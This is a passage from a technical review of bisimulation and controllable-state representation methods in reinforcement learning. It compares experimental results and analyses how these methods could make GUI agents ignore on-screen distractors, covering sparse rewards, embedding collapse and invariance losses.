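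Lamb and colleagues tested AC-State on a real robot arm that moves between nine positions. AC-State recovered all nine, while a one-step inverse model merged three of them, as the theory predicts. In a scene with a television, flashing lights and moving toys, AC-State's representation kept the arm's position and left out the background.

### A correction to the guarantee

*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) showed that D steps of prediction are not always enough, contrary to what the original proof assumed. To separate two states, the method needs a starting point from which the agent can reach both in the same number of steps, and that number can be larger than D. In one four-state example from the paper, D is 3, but the smallest such number for two of the states is 4. AC-State with a maximum of three steps therefore merges them, even though the agent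 can control which one it ends up in.

If such a starting point exists, 2D² + D steps are always enough. For D = 3, that is 21 steps instead of 3. Levine and colleagues also construct problems where about D²/2 steps are too few, so quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

In a periodic system, where the agent can return to a state only after a multiple of some fixed number of steps, there may be no suitable starting point. AC-State can fail in such a system no matter how many steps it uses. Levine and colleagues fix this with ACDF, which adds a second loss for predicting the next representation from the current one and the action. They prove that any encoder that minimizes the combined loss captures the controllable part correctly if the number of steps is large enough. This second loss is a form of self-prediction, which also did well in Luo and colleagues' comparison of bisimulation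 methods.

### Models that split the world in two

Some methods model the distractors explicitly and hide them from the policy. Task Informed Abstractions (TIA) learns one representation for the task and another for the distractors, and gives the policy only the task representation. It reconstructs the image from both, while an adversarial loss keeps information about the reward out of the distractor representation.

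Denoised MDPs classify information by whether the agent can control it and whether it affects the reward. According to Freed and colleagues, the policy receives only information that is both controllable and relevant to the reward.

Both methods must learn to model the distractors before they can discard them, which uses capacity that AC-State saves. They also depend on the environment dividing the way they assume. TIA assumes that the task and the distractors evolve independently, an assumption the TIA paper calls "too strong". A Denoised MDP cannot cleanly separate a distractor from the task if a common cause drives both.

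In the robot-arm tasks with photographed rooms, TIA scored 274 at lifting a cube and 47 at turning a tap, and the Denoised MDP scored 155 and 71. On both tasks, VIBES and the larger DreamerV3 model, which does not try to separate out distractors, each scored more than twice as high as either method. The comparison is rough because the TIA and Denoised MDP scores come from an earlier paper, with only three training runs each. It provides no evidence that explicitly separating relevant from irrelevant content helps on these tasks.

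### Things that matter but the agent cannot control

The main objection to keeping only what the agent controls is that other things can matter too. In Reacher, the arm-reaching task of the Distracting Control Suite, the agent can't move the target but needs to know where it is.

An inverse model can predict the arm's torques from two views of the arm without knowing where the target is. AC-State selects for the smallest encoder, which favours leaving the target out. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Lamb and colleagues say that their representation is enough for optimal behaviour only if the reward doesn't depend on the discarded part. The target can't be counted as part of the controllable state either, because the agent would then need a way to get from a state with the target on the left to one with the target on the right, and no sequence of actions does that.

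An agent can sometimes ignore something that affects the reward without harm. If it earned a bonus on sunny days regardless of its actions, it could ignore the weather and still choose the best actions. In Reacher, however, the agent needs to know where the target is because the best movement depends on it.

VIBES scored 930 on Reacher, while the best earlier method in the comparison, HRSSM, scored 598. This fits Freed and colleagues' hypothesis that many earlier methods underrepresent the target because the agent's actions don't affect it. VIBES has to keep everything that helps predict the reward, which includes the target. Its adversary seems to contribute little to this result, since VIBES scored 925 without it.

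The learned representations support part of this account. Freed and colleagues took camera frames from Reacher and found the frames with the most similar representations. These showed the arm in the same pose relative to the target, in front of different backgrounds. Sometimes the arm and target were rotated together, which doesn't change the torques the agent needs. VIBES therefore encodes the target compactly.

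A bias toward controllable content less clearly explains the other methods' low scores. DreamerV3 scored 332, even though it is also trained to predict rewards and image reconstruction doesn't particularly favor the arm over the target. The target may be too small to affect the reconstruction loss much when the image is busy. The comparison also leaves out AC-State, PPE, ACRO, TIA and Denoised MDPs, so it doesn't test the objection on the methods that the objection most concerns.

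The StarWM experiments come closer to a direct test, because StarWM's attention module learns partly by predicting the agent's actions. With a smooth background video, training the module to predict the reward in addition to the actions roughly doubled the score on Reacher. The objection doesn't apply to invariant causal prediction, which would keep the target because it is one of the causes of the reward.

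GUI agents face the same problem with the text of incoming messages. Suppose a user tells one to "accept the meeting if it starts before noon". The agent's click opens the invitation but doesn't affect the time written in it. To predict that click, an inverse model only needs to represent that the invitation was closed before and is open now. An encoder trained this way could drop the time, which decides whether the agent should accept. It could also keep irrelevant content that responds to clicks, such as a rotating banner with arrows.

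## What changes when relevance depends on the instruction?

Most of the robots in the visual control experiments had one task at a time, so their encoders could learn a fixed set of things to ignore. A GUI agent gets new instructions, and what it should ignore changes with them. An encoder that doesn't receive the instruction has to keep every detail that some instruction might need. In principle, bisimulation can solve this problem by taking goals into account as well as states. But researchers have tested this mainly with goals given as images, skills or logical formulas, and hardly ever with ordinary sentences.

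### Ten facts and ten instructions

Suppose an agent processes orders on a page with two buttons, Approve and Reject. The page shows ten yes-or-no facts about each order, such as whether the customer has paid and whether the address is complete. The facts are independent, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible pages. There are ten possible instructions, and each depends on a different fact. For example, one instruction is "approve the order if the customer has paid".

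For any one instruction, the pages fall into two classes of 512 each. An encoder trained only for the payment instruction can therefore discard the other nine facts.

Now suppose that one encoder serves all ten instructions but doesn't receive the instruction itself. The policy receives the instruction and the encoder's output. If the encoder gave the same representation to a paid order and an unpaid one, the policy would press the same button for both under the payment instruction, and one press would be wrong. The same argument applies to the other nine facts. Any two different pages differ in at least one fact, so the encoder needs 1,024 classes and can't discard any information.

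An encoder that receives both the instruction and the page does much better. It can sort all 10,240 combinations of page and instruction into two classes, those where Approve is right and those where Reject is right.

The agent can still succeed if the encoder doesn't receive the instruction, because the policy can pick out the fact it needs. But the nine irrelevant facts also reach the policy, which has to learn to ignore them. Without the instruction, the encoder can safely discard only content that no instruction depends on, such as a decorative pattern in the margin. Users can ask a GUI agent about almost any text or picture on a page, so there is little the encoder can safely discard.

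### One abstraction for each reward

VIBES uses a single reward function to learn what to discard, so on the order page it would need a separate encoder for each of the ten instructions. Freed and colleagues contrast this with DreamerV4, a predictive model trained on unlabelled video for no particular task. DreamerV4's representation can serve many tasks, but learning it requires a much larger model and much more data.

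Biza, Platt and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference*, learned an approximate bisimulation with a discrete set of abstract states and used it to plan for new goals. This can only work if the abstract states preserve the differences that matter to the new goal. If the encoder maps paid and unpaid orders to the same abstract state, a planner can't use that state to check whether an order has been paid.

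A GUI agent can't retrain its encoder for every instruction. The alternative is to make the goal part of what the encoder receives.

### Bisimulation over states and goals

Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, apply the bisimulation rule to pairs of a state and a goal. In their setting, a robot receives an image of its surroundings, s, and an image of the situation it should bring about, g. The reward is 1 when an action brings the robot to the goal and 0 otherwise. Two pairs are equivalent if, for every action a:

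R(s₁, a, g₁) = R(s₂, a, g₂)

P(G | s₁, a, g₁) = P(G | s₂, a, g₂) for every group G of equivalent pairs

The goal stays fixed while the robot acts, so each action leads to a new pair with the same goal.

On the shop page from earlier, changing the coupon code doesn't affect any reward when the instruction is to buy the cheapest kettle, so the old and new pages are equivalent when paired with that instruction, but not when paired with the instruction to copy the code. Page-instruction pairs can also be equivalent when their instructions differ. On the order page, a paid order under the payment instruction is equivalent to an order with a complete address under the address instruction, because Approve is the right action in both cases.

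The method, which Hansen-Estruch and colleagues call GCB, trains an encoder φ(s, g) for pairs. Its loss closely resembles the one in Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC):

( ‖φ(s₁, g₁) − φ(s₂, g₂)‖₁ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ × ‖φ(s₁′, g₁) − φ(s₂′, g₂)‖₂ )²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards the robot received, and s₁′ and s₂′ are the states it reached.

A second encoder, ψ, receives a single state without a goal. Training aims to satisfy the equation:

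ψ(g) − ψ(s) = φ(s, g)

The embedding φ represents the change that would turn the current state into the goal. In training, the method also subtracts φ(g, g), the embedding for a goal the robot has already reached. This embedding should be the same for every goal.

The equation lets the robot transfer a change from one scene to another. Suppose an example shows a red drawer open and then closed, and φ represents this change as (3, 0). If ψ represents a new scene with an open blue drawer as (1, 4), adding the two gives (4, 4), which should be close to the representation of the blue drawer closed. The result is invariant to the drawer's colour and equivariant to its position, because the goal keeps the drawer where it stands in the new scene.

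### Tests with drawers and buttons

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues tested GCB in a simulator where a robot arm moves a drawer to a given position. In a harder version, the robot either positions the top drawer of a stack or presses a button that opens or closes the bottom one. The colours, positions and orientations varied, and each scene contained up to four unrelated objects. Some experiments added real videos to the background. All methods learned from 50,000 recorded steps from a noisy expert that reached the goal in about 80% of attempts.

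In the analogy test, the robot received a start image and a goal image from a different scene, instead of an image of its own goal, and had to produce the corresponding change in its own scene. The table gives success rates in new scenes, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Drawer | Drawer, with video | Drawers and button | Drawers and button, with video | Analogy | Analogy, with video |
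|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCB | 53.3% | 44.8% | 44.0% | 32.2% | 40.3% | 30.3% |
| GCB with only φ | 26.9% | 26.1% | 35.8% | 25.5% | – | – |
| Image reconstruction | 46.3% | 26.1% | 52.2% | 11.5% | 28.0% | 11.2% |
| CURL | 25.9% | 28.3% | 38.2% | 19.8% | 16.2% | 12.3% |

Image reconstruction did best on the drawers and button when no video played, but its successes fell by more than three quarters when one did. GCB's successes fell by about a quarter. It had the highest success rate in every test with video, though it still failed in more than half of those attempts.

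The version with only φ, which is DBC applied to pairs of states and goals, performed little worse with the video in the single-drawer task. But it did worse than full GCB in all four tests that included it. Much of GCB's success therefore depended on the extra structure that ψ provides, not only on conditioning on the goal.

The analogy test is the closest of these experiments to following an instruction, because the example shows what kind of change to make but not the result in the robot's own scene. An example is still much more specific than a sentence, because it contains a complete before-and-after picture of one successful case.

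### The cost of serving every goal

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues also prove that ψ contains enough information to learn the best behaviour for any reward that depends only on the state. The proof assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, that its learning steps shrink at a suitable rate, and that every state can be a goal.

This guarantee leaves ψ little to discard. Since ψ doesn't receive the goal, it has to keep whatever is relevant to any goal, just as the order-page encoder has to serve all ten instructions. If the state includes the video frame behind the robot, and every state can be a goal, then one possible goal is a closed drawer with a particular frame behind it, so ψ has to keep the video. In the experiments, however, success depended on the drawers and the button, so the video was irrelevant to all the goals.

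Another of their results has the same implication. They treat a reward function as a weighted combination of goals and show that the values of two states differ by at most the weighted sum of their distances under those goals. This bound rules out harm from merging the two states only if their distance is zero under every goal with nonzero weight.

The paired encoder φ can discard different details for different goals. But the policy also receives ψ(s), so details that matter only for other goals can still reach it.

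### Comparing actions instead of rewards

GCB's distance between tasks also depends on how many steps they take, which Hansen-Estruch and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Suppose a robot can close a drawer in two steps from one position and in five from another, and each task ends when the drawer closes. The rewards differ at the second and fifth steps. With γ = 0.9, the distance between the two tasks is 0.9 + 0.9⁴, or about 1.56, even though both involve closing the same drawer.

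GCB can also make the opposite error and treat tasks that require different actions as equivalent. If one drawer is three steps to the left and another three steps to the right, a good policy receives the rewards 0, 0, 1 in both cases. GCB's training distance considers only the actions the policy takes, so the distance between these tasks is zero, although they require opposite movements. The full bisimulation relation would separate them because it compares the result of every action. GCB's trained embedding seems to avoid the most serious errors of this kind. Pairs that it placed close together usually showed the robot in a similar position relative to its target, with different drawer colours and unrelated objects.

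*Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban, 2026) replaces the difference in rewards with the difference in actions. If moving left is −1 and moving right is +1, the two actions differ by 2 at each of the three steps. The distance between the two drawer tasks is then 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 = 5.42 instead of zero.

They use this distance to learn skills that work in unfamiliar mazes. Training has four parts:

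1. An encoder places pairs of states and goals close together if they require similar sequences of actions.
2. A second encoder arranges the states so that the direction from each state to the next matches the embedding of that pair.
3. A third encoder groups states in which the same action causes a similar movement through this arrangement. Two open corridors in different corners of a maze can then look alike.
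4. Each skill learns to move in one direction and receives only the third encoder's output.

A skill such as walking north therefore gets little information about the layout of the maze. The layout still matters for reaching a destination, but a separate controller or planner handles that by choosing the next skill.

Abbasfar and colleagues trained the skills in one maze and then trained a controller to use them in new ones. The success rate averaged 82.9% over ten combinations of maze type, size and training data, compared with 52.3% for HILP, an earlier method that learns skills from the number of steps between states. When the agents could only plan in the new maze, without further training, the new method averaged 52.2% and the best alternative 45.6%. The advantage came from mazes with a simulated four-legged robot. When the agent was a simple moving point, two of the alternatives did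 much better than the new method.

When the experimenters also replaced their state representation with GCB's, success in new mazes fell from 83.9% to zero. HILP's representation gave the same result, so the failure wasn't specific to GCB. Both representations reflect how long it takes to get from one state to another, which depends on the layout of the maze.

These tests support discarding different information for different skills, but only in mazes. Abbasfar and colleagues motivate the method with the example of a kitchen robot that should be able to move a kettle whether or not the microwave door is open, but they did not test the method on a task like that.

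### Instructions written as logical formulas

A goal image describes a situation to reach, but many instructions ask for something else. "Buy the kettle without creating an account" also restricts how the agent completes the purchase. Two attempts could end on the same confirmation page even though only one followed the instruction. A reward that depends only on the current state therefore can't express this instruction unless the state records what the agent has already done. "Tell me which kettle is cheapest" asks for an answer and needn't change the screen.

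*Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Kan, 2026) expresses instructions in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually" and "until". One instruction requires a robot hand to approach a lid, grasp it, and then open it. The paper's method, LOTUS, rewrites the formula whenever the robot completes a step, so that it contains only what remains to be done.

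LOTUS uses a bisimulation distance between formulas. If F₁ and F₂ are two formulas, and F₁′ and F₂′ are what remains of them after an event, the distance is:

d(F₁, F₂) = the maximum over events of (1 − c) × |R₁ − R₂| + c × d(F₁′, F₂′)

R₁ and R₂ are the rewards for the event under each formula, and c is a weight between 0 and 1. In practice, LOTUS trains an approximation of this distance based on the current policy, much as DBC does.

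Once the robot has approached and grasped the lid, the rest of its instruction is equivalent to a new instruction to only open the lid, so the distance between the two is zero. A representation based on this distance can discard the earlier steps, which no longer matter.

The distance compares instructions and doesn't determine which parts of an image are relevant. LOTUS passes the policy both the observation and the representation of the instruction, so any distractors in the observation reach the policy too. It also relies on a labelling function that detects events such as "lid grasped". For a GUI agent, a function that could detect "the cheapest kettle is in the basket" would already have to solve much of the problem.

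Zhang and colleagues trained agents on formulas of limited size and tested them on more complex ones. In LetterWorld, a simple simulated environment, some tasks required the agent to reach several targets in a partly fixed order. The highest possible score was 1.

| Method | Familiar kinds of formula | Longer sequences | More parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| LOTUS's encoder alone | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
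| LTL2Action, an earlier method | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| No instruction | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The agent without an instruction scored almost perfectly on the familiar tasks, so high scores there are weak evidence that an agent follows its instruction. The harder formulas are a better test, and LOTUS did best on them. However, bisimulation alone may not explain its advantage over its own encoder, because the full method also trains the encoder directly on rewards.

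### Relevance that changes during a task

Relevance can change even when the instruction stays the same. An agent told to buy the cheapest kettle needs the price list until it has found that kettle, and then it needs the checkout form. If the site asks for a delivery date, the calendar becomes relevant for only a few steps.

Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, studied this in agents that act through text in simulated homes and science laboratories. Such agents usually receive the whole history of their observations and actions at every step. Chittepu and colleagues replaced the history with a short record and used a language model to search for a program that updates it. They accepted a program if the agent kept at least 90% of its success rate with the full history, and among accepted programs they favored those that produced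 shorter records.

The program for finding and moving an object shows how relevance changes. While the agent is looking for the object, the record lists the places it has searched and those left to search. When the object comes into view, the program stores its location, changes the current phase from "search" to "pickup" and clears the list of places left to search.

Chittepu and colleagues learned a separate program for each of ten kinds of task. The table gives six of them, with the average length of the agent's input in tokens (words or pieces of words).

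| Task | Tokens, full history | Tokens, short record | Success, full history | Success, short record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object | 281 | 82 | 100% | 96% |
| Heat an object and put it away | 555 | 172 | 74% | 85% |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 296 | 247 | 95% | 100% |
| Move two objects | 430 | 402 | 90% | 86% |
| Classify things | 395 | 169 | 50% | 44% |
| Experiment with forces | 394 | 412 | 42% | 75% |

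The savings ranged from zero to 71%. The rise in success on the forces task is probably due to chance, since the agent with the full history scored from 42% to 92% on it in different runs.

For the two-object and forces tasks, the search ended with programs that mostly keep the recent history. A better search might find something shorter, so the small saving doesn't prove that these tasks need more information. The evidence is stronger that the agents needed what the programs kept. Hiding seven of the eight groups of information in the records significantly lowered success, by as much as 36.1 percentage points.

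Each program serves one kind of task, and a new kind requires a new search. The method is therefore less narrow than an encoder for a single reward, but it still doesn't identify what is relevant from an unfamiliar instruction.

### Ambiguous and unfamiliar wording

A language model can make that judgment without new training. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, used GPT-4 to decide what a robot should see. Their method, language-guided abstraction (LGA), has three steps:

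1. It turns the image into a list of objects and their features.
2. GPT-4 receives the instruction and decides which objects and features are relevant.
3. The method converts the answer into a mask, an image in which the relevant objects are white and everything else is black.

The policy learns from demonstrations and receives only the mask, not the instruction. If GPT-4 selects correctly, adding an irrelevant object to the scene leaves the policy's input unchanged, so the policy is invariant to that object by design.

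Peng and colleagues tested LGA in a simulator with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures. For some instructions, such as "something to drink water out of", GPT-4 had to work out which objects qualified. Policies trained with GPT-4's selections did about as well as those trained with people's selections. They also handled new colours and added distractors better than an ordinary imitation learner that received the image and the instruction.

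In another experiment, the robot saw either a tomato or an apple during training, with instructions such as "Bring me a tomato". In testing, both were present, and the instructions included a new one, "Bring me a fruit". LGA again did better than the ordinary learner. GPT-4 could already identify which objects counted as fruit, so the policy didn't have to learn the word from demonstrations.

LGA relies on the language model to judge relevance, whereas bisimulation determines it from rewards and next states. If GPT-4 leaves out something the task needs, the policy cannot recover it. Peng and colleagues also tested a version that keeps the original image alongside the mask, which avoids this problem but also keeps the distractors. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, also from 2024, extends LGA to users' preferences, which can matter when the instruction doesn't state them.

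LGA also assumes that the relevant features are visible in a single scene, that software can separate them from the rest of the image, and that words can describe them. Relative position may be hard to capture this way, and instructions for GUI agents often depend on it, as in "open the link below the second result". In the simulator, LGA received perfect outlines and descriptions of the objects. On a real robot, it completed both test tasks consistently, and most of its failures came from errors in describing the objects.

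### Bisimulation with language models

Little work combines bisimulation with natural language, and none of the methods here learns which screens are equivalent under a written instruction. *Action Conditioned Bisimulation For GUI Agent Memory* (2026) applies bisimulation to screens, but uses it to organize an agent's memory.

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, apply a bisimulation-style distance to the text histories of agents that use software tools. They start two runs from the same history and compare the actions at each step. A language model that judges whether one text implies another gives a difference of 0 if each action implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The total is:

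U = average difference between the next actions + γ × average U after those actions

Using this measure as a training signal made agents more consistent in seven of eight model-benchmark combinations and improved their final task progress in all eight.

But the measure doesn't include reward, so it can't show whether an agent is ignoring the right things. If the user wants a kettle and the agent clicks the towel coupon in every run, then continues in the same way each time, its divergence is zero.

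## What do these methods need that a computer screen does not supply?

The experiments in visual control relied on conditions that GUI agents rarely have. The agent usually earned a reward at every step, a simulator could easily supply hundreds of thousands of steps, the agent's actions did not affect the distractors, and the encoder was small enough to train from scratch. Simulated websites and rewards for single steps can make up for some of what GUI agents lack, but many distractors on a screen still respond to the agent's clicks and interfere with its task.

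### One reward per task

The simulated cheetah in the Control Suite earns a reward at every step based on its speed, while a GUI agent usually gets a single score at the end of the task.

*CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 22,361 steps in 1,105 attempts at desktop tasks, or about 20 per attempt. If an agent takes 20 steps per attempt and succeeds 30% of the time, 100 attempts produce 2,000 steps and 30 rewards, so 1.5% of steps carry a reward. Two randomly chosen steps differ in reward when exactly one of them carries a reward, which has a probability of 2 × 0.015 × 0.985, or about 3%.

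Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) and similar methods learn from pairs of states whose rewards differ. For the other 97% of pairs, the reward term in the training loss is zero, and the target distance depends entirely on the encoder's own estimate of the distance between the next states.

### How the representation collapses

Before the agent's first success, every reward is zero, so an encoder can reduce the metric loss to zero by giving every screen the same representation. The distance between any two screens, the distance between the next screens, and the difference in reward are then all zero. This failure is called embedding collapse.

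Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, derived how the average distance depends on the rewards. In the policy-dependent metric, the distance between two states is their difference in reward plus γ times the distance between their next states. If transitions are deterministic and the policy visits states with stable frequencies, the next states have the same average distance as the current ones. The average distance D and the average reward difference R then satisfy D = R + γD, so:

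D = R / (1 − γ)

In the example, R is about 0.03. With γ = 0.9, D is about 0.3 out of a maximum of 10. If every step instead earned a random reward between 0 and 1, R would be 1/3 and D would be about 3.3, eleven times as large. If the agent never succeeds, D is zero.

Small distances between states can still be correct. The risk of wrongly merging states is greatest early in training, because the policy-dependent metric reflects only the rewards that the current policy collects. If that policy always fails, the checkout page and the home page look equivalent. The encoder may then merge them, which prevents the policy from learning to act differently on them. The original metric avoids this problem because it compares every action and so counts rewards the agent has yet to find, but it is impractical to compute from images.

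GUI agents rarely start with no successes at all. In *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026) started from an agent that already completed 48.8% of its attempts at 83 simulated phone tasks. But it failed all four of its attempts at 31 of the tasks, so every reward for those was zero.

### Remedies for collapse

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong changed DBC in three ways. They limited the size of the representations, which prevents the opposite failure, where distances grow without bound. They added an intrinsic reward for reaching situations that the agent's model predicts badly. They also trained the encoder to support predictions of the agent's actions, so that it had to keep some information even without rewards.

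They tested the size limit and intrinsic reward on a pole-balancing task that gave a reward only when the pole was within 1% of the usual range of angles. DBC struggled even without distractors. Plain soft actor-critic (SAC) solved the clean task but failed when the input contained many random numbers. Agents with both changes solved both versions. In another task with sparse rewards, driving a car up a hill, only agents with both changes succeeded.

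Intrinsic rewards and action prediction both provide extra signal, but each has a drawback on a screen. A banner that shows a new advertisement on every visit is hard to predict, so an intrinsic reward could encourage the agent to look at advertisements if the encoder still represents them. An encoder trained to predict actions can still discard a price or a meeting time, because clicks don't change them.

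*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* describes a newer remedy, TEB, which replaces the actual difference in reward with the difference between two random samples from a learned reward predictor. The predictor's spread can't fall below a set minimum, so the expected difference stays above zero even when every reward is zero. On six robot-arm tasks with sparse rewards, TEB outperformed every method it was compared with, including RAP, the metric method that did best on images in Luo and colleagues' study.

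However, the random part of the samples separates all pairs of states, including two screens that differ only in a banner, so it prevents collapse but doesn't indicate which differences matter. TEB also trains a predictor on the total reward over several steps, which may be more useful for GUI agents because it spreads a final reward to the steps just before it. If the total covered five steps, 7.5% of the steps in the example would carry some reward instead of 1.5%.

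Self-prediction needs no reward, and it filtered out more noise than the metric losses did in Luo and colleagues' isolated test. But the noise in that test was random at every step, which made it impossible to predict. A banner that stays in place is easy to predict, so self-prediction does little to make the encoder discard it.

### Rewards for single steps

A designer can also supply more rewards. Chai and colleagues recorded a stronger model's successful attempts and saved the app's state along the way. Their agent then resumed from a saved state, proposed one action and received a reward of 1 if the action matched the stronger model's, and 0 otherwise. If half the proposals match, half of random pairs differ in reward, compared with 3% in the earlier example.

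This requires a rule for when two actions count as the same. In their rule, two clicks match if the coordinates differ by at most 5% of the screen's width and height. Two swipes match if they go in the same direction, and any two text entries match, even if the text differs.

The rule works as a rough training signal, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which screens are equivalent. Typing "kettle" and typing "towel" get the same reward. On a screen 1,000 pixels wide and high, a click can be off by 50 pixels in each direction and still match, so it might hit the button that accepts an offer instead of the one that closes it. An equally good route to the goal gets no reward if the stronger model didn't take it.

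According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), sparse rewards slow learning, but very frequent ones encourage agents to exploit flaws in the scoring.

### The cost of experience

Freed and colleagues gave each agent 500,000 steps on a single task in the Distracting Control Suite, and Luo and colleagues used about two million. If each step on a real interface takes 5 seconds, 500,000 steps take about 29 days on one machine, or about 7 hours on 100 machines running in parallel.

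Recent work on GUI agents replaces this assumption with measured times. The survey reports that a single step takes 0.5 to 2 seconds. *GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared real apps with lightweight copies generated by a code-writing model. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), an attempt takes about 5 minutes on average and is limited to 60 steps, which implies an average of at least 5 seconds per step.

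| Source of the timing | Seconds per step | 500,000 steps on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, generated apps | 0.42 | 2.4 days |
| *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, typical range | 0.5–2.0 | 3–12 days |
| Chai and colleagues, replaying actions in simulated phone apps | 1.57 | 9 days |
| Cao and colleagues, real apps | 4.81 | 28 days |
| *CUA-Universe*, desktop, including the model's own time | at least 5 | at least 29 days |

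The timings cover different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. In most cases the interface is the slow part. *MintAct* (2026) and *Android Coach* (2026) both report that waiting for the interface takes longer than running the model.

Large developers compensate for the delay by running many machines at once. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) reports running up to 512 Android environments on ten servers, and Wang and colleagues used 2,000 virtual machines. UI-TARS-2, a GUI agent described in *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), was trained on thousands of machines. At 5 seconds per step, 2,000 machines would finish 500,000 steps in about 21 minutes.

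For a well-equipped laboratory, the number of instructions is a bigger obstacle than the time per step. Wang and colleagues made 1,000 updates to their model, each using 16 attempts at 128 tasks. At about 20 steps per attempt, that is roughly 41 million steps, far more than in any of the control experiments. But the training set had 10,858 tasks, so this was only about 3,800 steps per task. The standard training that Chai and colleagues used for comparison took 71,500 steps for 83 phone tasks (about 860 per task) and 40,500 steps for 80 web tasks (about 510 per task).

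Training on each of the 10,858 tasks for 500,000 steps would take 5.4 billion steps. Wang and colleagues' run took about five days, using 192 graphics processors for the smaller of their two models and 512 for the larger. At that pace, 5.4 billion steps would take almost two years. This estimate is pessimistic because an encoder that receives the instruction can reuse much of what it learns from one task in another. But no control experiment shows that bisimulation works with a few thousand steps per task.

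### Distractors that respond to clicks

In the exogenous block MDP, noise evolves on its own and never affects the task. A video behind a robot fits this model, but a pop-up in front of a web page does not. The agent can close the pop-up with a click, so its next state depends on the agent's action. While it is open, it also changes what other clicks do.

Suppose buying the kettle earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. On the clear page, clicking the buy button is worth 1. If a pop-up covers the button, the best action is to close the pop-up, which is worth 0.9 because the purchase comes one step later. Clicking where the buy button should be does nothing and delays the purchase by another step, so it is worth 0.81.

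Data augmentation requires that changes to a page not alter the value of any action. Adding this pop-up alters the value of at least one action, so the pages with and without it are not a valid pair for a consistency loss.

The bisimulation rule doesn't assume independent noise, and it handles this case correctly. The buy button gives different rewards on the two pages, so the rule keeps the pages apart. But the proof that the metric removes all the noise no longer applies, and neither does the guarantee for AC-State, the method that keeps what the agent can control.

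A good encoder would record that the pop-up is open and where its close button is, but usually not what it advertises. The advertisement can matter under the full bisimulation rule, which compares every action, including clicking on the advertisement. If one advertisement opens in a new tab and another replaces the shop page, the agent needs different actions to get back, so the rule separates the two pop-ups. A policy-dependent metric would treat them as the same if the agent never clicked on either.

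Screens also violate the assumption that each observation reveals the full state. A screenshot may not show whether the agent has saved a form or what is further down the page. VIBES, the method that replaces distances with an adversary, does not need this assumption because its encoder receives the whole history of observations and actions.

### Attaching a loss to a pretrained model

VIBES had about 3.3 million learned parameters in the robot-arm tasks. The agent that Chai and colleagues trained has about 4 billion, and the two models that Wang and colleagues trained have 35 billion and 397 billion. The three larger models had learned from large collections of images and text before attempting any of the tasks.

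A control encoder begins with no notion of a pole or a background, but a pretrained vision-language model can already read a banner and recognize that it advertises towels. It may still act on the banner, as GPT-4o did when it accepted pop-up offers unrelated to its goal. For a pretrained model, an invariance method therefore has to change how the model uses what it recognizes, without damaging its existing knowledge.

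It also can't rely on the bottleneck in VIBES, which limits each representation to 50 noisy numbers. Wang and colleagues' image encoder uses roughly one vector for every patch of 32 × 32 pixels, so a 1,000 × 1,000 screenshot becomes about 1,000 vectors, which leaves plenty of room to encode the banner.

An invariance loss compares the model's response to two versions of a page, and it could do so at several points:

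- **Image features.** Many vision-language models encode the screenshot before combining it with the instruction. A loss at this point would remove the towel banner for every user, including the one who wants the coupon code. Some training methods also keep the pretrained model fixed, in which case the loss could only affect layers added on top.
- **Hidden states.** These are the vectors inside the language model, where the screenshot and the instruction meet. Such models usually process their input in order, so what comes first can't depend on what comes later. Wang and colleagues put the instruction before the screenshots, which lets the vectors for the banner depend on what the user wants. If the screenshot came first, only the vectors after the instruction could.
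- **Action probabilities.** A loss here compares what the agent would do on the two pages and leaves the model free to represent the banner internally.

Comparing hidden states patch by patch fails when the layout shifts. If the banner becomes taller, the patch that used to show the kettle may now show the banner. Comparing only the vector the model uses to produce its action avoids this problem, but that vector should change too if the click has to move.

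For action probabilities, a common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If π₁(a) and π₂(a) are the probabilities of action a on the two pages, it is:

sum over actions a of π₁(a) × log[ π₁(a) / π₂(a) ]

Suppose the agent chooses the kettle with probability 0.9 and the coupon with probability 0.1 when the banner is plain, but with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 when the banner is brighter. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. As with other consistency losses, an agent that always made the same wrong choice would have zero loss, so training also needs a reward or examples of correct actions.

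Coordinates complicate the comparison because many GUI agents write them as text, so clicks at 400 and 401 are different outputs even if both hit the same button. The loss needs a rule for grouping such clicks, and when the layout shifts, it must move one set of clicks to match the other before comparing them. Moving them would be easier with GUI-Actor, a model in the survey that produces a map of likely click positions instead of written coordinates, because the loss could shift the whole map.

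Reinforcement learning for language models often already includes a term similar to an invariance loss. That term compares the current model with an earlier copy of itself on the same input, while an invariance loss would compare one model's outputs on two inputs. Wang and colleagues turned the existing term off because it hadn't improved results in early trials, and doing so freed memory. An invariance loss would add computation, since the model would have to process a second version of each page.

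### What simulated websites can supply

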